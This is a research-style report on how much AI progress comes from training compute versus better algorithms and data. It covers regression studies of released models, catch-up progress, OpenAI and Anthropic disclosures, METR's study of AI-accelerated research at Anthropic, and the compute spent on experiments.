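Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. Forethought expects it to grow, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with better pretraining gained more from further reinforcement learning, which fits this expectation. But those experiments used only one training method, so they can't show whether newer reinforcement learning methods save more compute at larger scales.

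## Statistical studies of released models

The experiments on algorithmic savings used small models, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach commercial scale. Statistical studies use models that developers have already released. These models span a much wider range of compute and contain innovations that nobody has tested separately, but no researcher controlled what changed from one model to the next.

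### Separating compute from release date

Most of these studies use regression to predict a model's performance from its training compute and release date. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, researchers attribute the difference to algorithmic progress and express it as a compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why a statistical study of released models can be better than measuring the compute needed to reach one chosen score, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy. Early methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, and better algorithms then seem to account for nearly all the progress.

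Regression has its own weakness, which a small made-up example shows.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10²³ | 40 |
| B | 2024 | 10²⁴ | 50 |
| C | 2025 | 10²⁵ | 60 |

Suppose that compute rises tenfold each year and the score rises by 10 points. Two explanations would fit this data perfectly. If the extra compute provides 8 of those points and better methods provide 2, a year of progress in methods is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(2/8), or about 1.8. If compute provides 4 points and better methods provide 6, it is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(6/4), or about 32.

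Only a model that departs from the trend can settle the question. Suppose a fourth model, released in 2025 and trained with 10²³ FLOP, scores 52. It beats model A by 12 points with the same compute, which implies 6 points of progress a year and the 32-fold figure. But its developer may have been unusually skilled or distilled it from model C. If an ordinary developer's model would have scored 44, the correct figure is 1.8. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who trains small models in later years and how they train them.

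### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known study of this kind is the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training data and loss on standard text collections. They took the formula from the Chinchilla experiments and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

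L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−g(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−h(Y−Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a base year, and g and h are the rates at which better methods shrink the two reducible terms. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it falls by a factor of roughly 3 each year.

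Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the factor of 22,000 for algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. This gave 60–95% to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The share for algorithms shrank over time, from 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the share shrank because compute grew faster.

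They acknowledge the main problem, which is that developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time. No model in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents change over time predicted the performance of held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, so the data can't show whether the gains depend on scale. The preferred version more or less assumes that they don't. It puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7-fold, whereas the extrapolation from ablations put it in the hundreds.

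The formula's assumption that all developers are equally good at any given time may matter even more. In his newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also gives a wider confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

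In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of date, since the two are correlated. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then measured the effect of compute only within families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each.

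If capability rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and better methods add Δb a year, the yearly saving is:

e^(Δb/k)

The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which gives a roughly sixfold saving each year. Because k is in the exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the estimated saving.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
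| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The low end of the range from 1 to 50 would mean no progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also assume that k is the same for every model and never changes, which means better methods save the same proportion of compute at any scale. They say they lacked the data to test this assumption, and the ablation experiments suggest it is wrong.

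On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. Methods therefore account for roughly half the improvement, a larger share than in the 2024 study. Reasoning models may explain part of the difference between the studies, because the calculation includes only training compute, so any benefit from longer reasoning at inference is counted as algorithmic progress.

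### How much depends on the developer

Whitfill's objection is a reason to estimate each developer's skill separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and left out reasoning models. They corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Their regression then divided each model's log-odds into parts for its compute, release period and developer, plus an unexplained remainder.

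Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute, or about 3.5 times a year. Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. This share may be so large partly because many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with almost identical compute. The team traced 770 of the leaderboard's models to only 211 base models.

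Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They also broke down two changes over time, the rise in the best model's score from 30.2% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and the decrease in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
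|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise in scores at the frontier. Below the frontier, better methods let a developer reach the same score with one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer's own skill contributed about equally to that reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

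The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. For large proprietary models they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution to the log-odds would fall from 2.9 to at most 2.2, still most of the total. When they repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, compute remained the main source of improvement at the frontier.

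The effect of compute is uncertain. In a separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. With that slope, shared progress would be equivalent to a compute increase of about 50 times instead of 7.5. If, in addition, GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would explain only about half of the improvement in the best model. Compute was probably still the largest factor, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as 80–90%.

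Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay in front without superior access to compute. Their evidence is stronger on the gap between large and small developers than on the order among the leaders. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times more efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to establish that they had any advantage over small developers. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

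### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The 50-fold and 8,000-fold savings are reductions in the computing power a developer needs to match an old result. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this catch-up progress and estimates it at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, far above the other figures. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

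The author took several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the author found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach that score. The median reduction across scores was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported scores was about 60-fold.

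The individual slopes vary widely. At a score of 20, eight models over 28 months gave a saving of 8.6 times a year. At 45, six models over seven months gave about 30,000. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic attributed the high estimates to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their level of capability. The author removed both models and got 44 and 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Later models may be more closely tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference. The author expected a saving of 20 times the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

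Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier. If the leading developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 10²⁵ FLOP by training on its outputs, catch-up progress is tenfold. But the leader can't build a better model this way, because no better model exists to learn from. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. A rival also benefits from knowing that a result is possible, and sometimes from knowing how the leader achieved it.

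Frontier progress, meaning what the developers with the most compute gain from better methods, is harder to measure. Measuring it properly would require training a huge model with old methods and testing how poorly it performs. Hardly anyone would pay for this, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
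| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | About 3.5 times | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (author's forecast) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Fast catch-up is compatible with the view that leading the field depends on compute. Even if followers match last year's best results with a tiny fraction of the compute, producing this year's may still take the most compute. But fast catch-up means that a lead in compute gives only a temporary advantage.

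### Small models that beat large ones

The AI researcher Sara Hooker draws a more sceptical conclusion from the success of small models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better while assessing rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she also plots two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models and finds that this pattern is systematic.

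Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, distillation and reasoning step by step. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that many specific abilities improve irregularly with scale. She expects future progress to come from inference compute, synthetic data and better interfaces between people and models.

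Hooker's examples compare numbers of parameters, but a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one. Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher using about the same amount of compute. By the 6ND rule, an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 180-billion-parameter one if it sees 22.5 times as much text. Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth of the size of GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Hooker is therefore right that size has become a poor guide to capability, but this is much weaker evidence that compute has.

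The comparison also sets some of the best small models against large ones that were weak for their size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used thousands of open models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, for four periods ending in March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of new models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of what they expected. The limit kept rising on competition mathematics.

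If better methods were steadily replacing compute in small models, the limit should have risen everywhere. The regression by Mertens and colleagues fits this result well. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold shared progress it estimates on MMLU-Pro came before mid-2024, and its estimates for the last two periods are almost identical. But both studies exclude or barely cover the leading reasoning models, so neither can show that progress had stopped at the frontier.

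Another finding by Zhang and colleagues supports Hooker. Among base models, which have had no training after pretraining, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. Only the best scores after fine-tuning rose much more consistently with compute. Compute therefore seems to predict a model's potential performance better than its actual performance, and a developer who wastes compute can easily lose to a smaller rival.

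Small models may also perform well because of large ones. In a 2024 post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". In his view, the next generation's training data mixes reasoning with many facts, and developers need large models to rewrite it into a better form. If he is right, counting only a small model's own training compute leaves out much of what was needed to produce the model.

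### Data quality as an omitted cause

Karpathy's argument suggests that better data is a cause of progress that most of these regressions leave out. If developers improve their data while they increase compute, the benefit of the better data will appear in a regression as an effect of compute or of the passage of time. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they couldn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

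Anson Ho has since come to think that much of the measured progress comes from data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at his best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year, it should be about a million times more efficient. In the newsletter post for Epoch AI, he finds it hard to believe that the differences between the two architectures explain a gain that large. He cites Beren Millidge's argument that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they care about. One of Millidge's examples is Microsoft's Phi series, so better data might explain much of the 60-fold advantage that Mertens and colleagues found for Microsoft. Ho isn't fully convinced, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

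In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and through "scaling the compute to develop that data in the first place". He treats reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. The model must sometimes succeed for this to work, so developers also pay experts in each field to write examples and marking schemes.

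He doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models need less data, but under the Chinchilla formula this helps only up to a point. With an infinitely large model, the A/N^a term disappears, and the data needed for the same loss falls by a factor of:

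(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This is about 8.5 with the published exponents and 7 with the re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, close to Patel's factor of about 10. In that formula, compute used to make the model larger can replace only a modest amount of data.

Patel's other evidence is that rivals, including developers of open models, catch up within months. He argues that they can distil data from a leader's product but not its training tricks, so data must be driving progress. This is suggestive at best, because rivals can also learn methods from published research or rediscover them, and data could help them catch up even if something else drove the leader's progress.

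Even if he is right, the consequences for compute depend on where the data came from. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate and check solutions, then trains a model on the good ones with 10²⁴. If it matches an older model that took 10²⁵, a regression that counts only the final training run will show a tenfold algorithmic gain, although total compute hasn't changed. Data from human experts can have the opposite effect. If developers buy more of it as their training runs grow, a regression may overstate the effect of compute by including improvements that came from the experts' work.

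## What developers and auditors report from inside the companies

Researchers doing statistical studies have to guess how much compute went into the leading models, and they can't see how developers prepared the training data. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a few measurements of their own, and Anthropic let an outside organisation look at many more. This evidence comes directly from frontier developers, but they decided what the public would see.

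### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The trend towards ever larger models first broke after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, yet many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer and used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

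Scaling still seems to have worked for GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolates benchmark performance from earlier models and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for its compute, which fits the fixed-methods reading. It was still a poor use of money, because developers had found cheaper ways to get similar improvements. GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better.

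OpenAI was also short of chips. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied about half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing power to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. The same increase over three years requires about fivefold growth a year, close to the rate at which the largest training runs have grown since 2020.

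If this explanation is right, GPT-5 was smaller partly because compute was scarce, so its size doesn't suggest that compute had stopped mattering. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But the explanation depends on an outsider's estimate of OpenAI's chips.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and linked particular losses to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

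| Model | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model tested on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Further abilities that he can't predict |

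OpenAI measured these losses on its internal code, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 on ordinary text. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The figures therefore show that lower loss and new abilities appeared together, but not that one caused the other.

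The losses are also hard to convert into compute. Scaling laws describe the reducible loss, which is the part above a floor, and Pachocki doesn't know where the floor is. If the loss on code follows the same exponent as the re-fit of the Chinchilla data, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to about 5 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.3, 13 times with a floor of 0.5, and 1,100 times with a floor of 0.7. The exponent for code may well be different.

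Even a reliable figure for effective compute would combine the effects of more chips and better methods. OpenAI doesn't separate the two when it explains the steep fall in loss during 2026. It credits only a smaller part of the fall to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. Without FLOP figures for those models, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from compute.

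### Models with similar losses and different abilities

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, Kaplan published loss curves for Claude models and compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

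| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have restricted the weaker model first. Kaplan explains that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. This is good evidence that pretraining alone is a poor measure of progress.

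It is much weaker evidence against the importance of compute. At least some of the 6.5-point difference between o1 and o3 probably came from the more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Both models also use extra inference compute.

GPT-4o is a better comparison for GPT-4.5, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored ten points higher. It was also newer, and improvements in the later stages of training may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is what we would expect under the fixed-methods reading.

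### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

According to the same reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. IT之家 credits the disclosure to Kaplan, while *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, credits it to a post by McCandlish. According to the newspaper, some of these models were among the best in the industry, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

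A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore strong evidence against judging developers by their largest training run. In 2025, Anthropic had said something similar about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

A single training run uses a tiny part of the computing Anthropic's chips can do in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the company has the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second during training, together they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. Ten such runs would take less than a month. In practice a developer would use fewer chips for longer, but most of the year's compute would still be available for experiments, generating data and serving customers.

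Some of that compute may also go into larger models used to train smaller ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* discusses a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that developers had held back large models, including Claude 3.5 Opus, to use them to improve smaller ones. The article objects that a company with a dramatically better model could have done this and also sold access at a high price. That is a reasonable argument against the large models having been dramatically better, but a model can be too expensive to sell and still be useful for producing training data. If Anthropic trained its 2026 models this way, the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves out some of the compute they required.

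Anthropic said only that most of its 2026 models were below the line, and several outside researchers believe that Claude Mythos, its largest type of model, came from a much bigger training run.

Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, so it has reason to want to appear efficient. Low compute figures could also exempt some Claude models from California's AI safety law, SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. But avoiding regulation seems unlikely to explain the disclosure, because Anthropic had already recommended cutting the threshold to a tenth of its current level.

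Anthropic's spending is consistent with a continued need for compute. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company may spend $750 billion on more computing power in the coming years. Customers will use some of that computing power, but most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. McCandlish himself says that compute is still important for AI research, according to 自由時報.

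### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed look inside a developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

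METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

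The result depends on which models METR counts. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4. The difference might be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than they do.

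The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that the acceleration at Anthropic "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". METR is confident of this, but much less sure of its guess that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It gives little weight to informal polls in which staff thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because a faster worker doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

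METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Compute could still be a key input even if the finding is right, because a company that depends heavily on chips won't run into a compute bottleneck as long as it keeps buying enough of them.

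The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, arguing that revealing what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

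An earlier case shows why independent access was valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic put the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2 in the public version but considered a higher factor plausible in the private one, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of 2 as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy requires that progress be twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and that automation plausibly be the cause rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and a later filing acknowledged that it had crossed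 it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If that account is right, Anthropic now roughly agrees with METR about the speed of progress and its cause.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The strongest criticism of the 1.9 figure that 80,000 Hours found comes from Toby Ord. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about compute. A developer's training compute can grow steadily on average but reach its released models in a few large steps, and a large step soon after October 2025 would make the later trend look steeper.

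dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test a similar idea. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. With so few models, the chart can't settle whether there was a jump, a change of slope or both. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a fair defence of METR, but it asks readers to rely on evidence they can't see.

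Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the people behind the Mythos advances confirmed they made them "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". The article lists larger training compute as another likely factor. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to October 2026.

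A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread by a pseudonymous writer, suggests another cause: Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same about a year later, and neither company has doubled its speed twice.

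If so, a method that takes a lot of compute produced the acceleration. Kaplan's figures only partly fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out well before October 2025, scored seven points more than Claude 3.6 Sonnet with almost the same pretraining loss. Anthropic was therefore already gaining from later stages of training, though perhaps on a much smaller scale.

### How much of the progress still comes from compute

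Even if METR is right about the acceleration, something other than compute could have caused it. Compute may have driven much of the earlier progress and may still contribute just as much each year.

The possible contribution is easy to calculate with effective compute, where growth in training compute and growth from better methods add up on a logarithmic scale. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from growing training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate while total progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, progress in methods must speed up by a factor of:

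(1.9 − s) / (1 − s)

Compute's share of current progress is then s/1.9.

| Compute's share of earlier progress | Required speed-up in methods | Compute's share of current progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 times | 11% |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 21% |
| 58% | 3.1 times | 31% |
| 80% | 5.5 times | 42% |

The first two rows roughly match a guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of progress, although data spending makes up some of the rest. The 58% figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and 80% is the low end of the share Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute at the frontier. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that compute's earlier share was between a third and a half.

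In this simple model, compute's share falls but its yearly contribution stays the same. But if its earlier share was 40% and training compute had stopped growing in October 2025, better methods would still have made progress 1.5 times as fast as before.

That conclusion assumes methods would have improved just as quickly without more compute, which is doubtful. Cotra points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Pachocki thinks deep learning depends on experiments more than mathematics does. METR's confident statement covers only the growth of training compute, so Anthropic's experiment compute may have grown faster than before.

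Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, compute was still an input, because Claude uses inference compute whenever it writes code or runs an experiment for a researcher. If Anthropic doubled its rate of progress by running many more copies of Claude, it replaced some human labour with compute, and it could have done so while keeping its final training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP.

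## How much compute AI research itself needs

Even if better methods drove much of Anthropic's recent progress, its researchers needed compute to find them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the full argument in the voice of an imagined sceptic. The sceptic argues that nobody can work out in advance which ideas will improve a model, so researchers have to run experiments. Better planning lets them learn more from the same compute, but only up to a point. New ideas also get harder to find, so with a fixed amount of compute, progress would eventually slow however many researchers there were.

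The argument comes up most often in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. It also supports the leadership reading, because if finding good methods takes a lot of experimental compute, the developers with the most compute will tend to find them first. Under the total-use reading, compute used for experiments counts as much as compute used for final training runs.

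### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its compute budget in 2024, using press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, where the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research in 2024. It then combined the training and research figures, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two. Most of the half billion dollars for final runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days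 at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $390 million.

Denain and Wu explain that the $4.5 billion covers experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that OpenAI never released. The figures include projections for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

OpenAI's research budget has grown since then. Its spending on research and development compute was projected at about $9 billion for 2025, according to Epoch AI, which thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its total compute budget for 2025.

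These budgets show how much OpenAI thought was worth spending on experiments, which may be more than it needed to spend. A rival that learns which ideas worked could skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that such rivals should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. The evidence for this is inconclusive. MiniMax does spend a larger share, but it falls from 22.6% to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

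### The compute behind published innovations

A company's total spending can't show how much compute it takes to find a particular idea. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated this for 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

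| Innovation | FLOP | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
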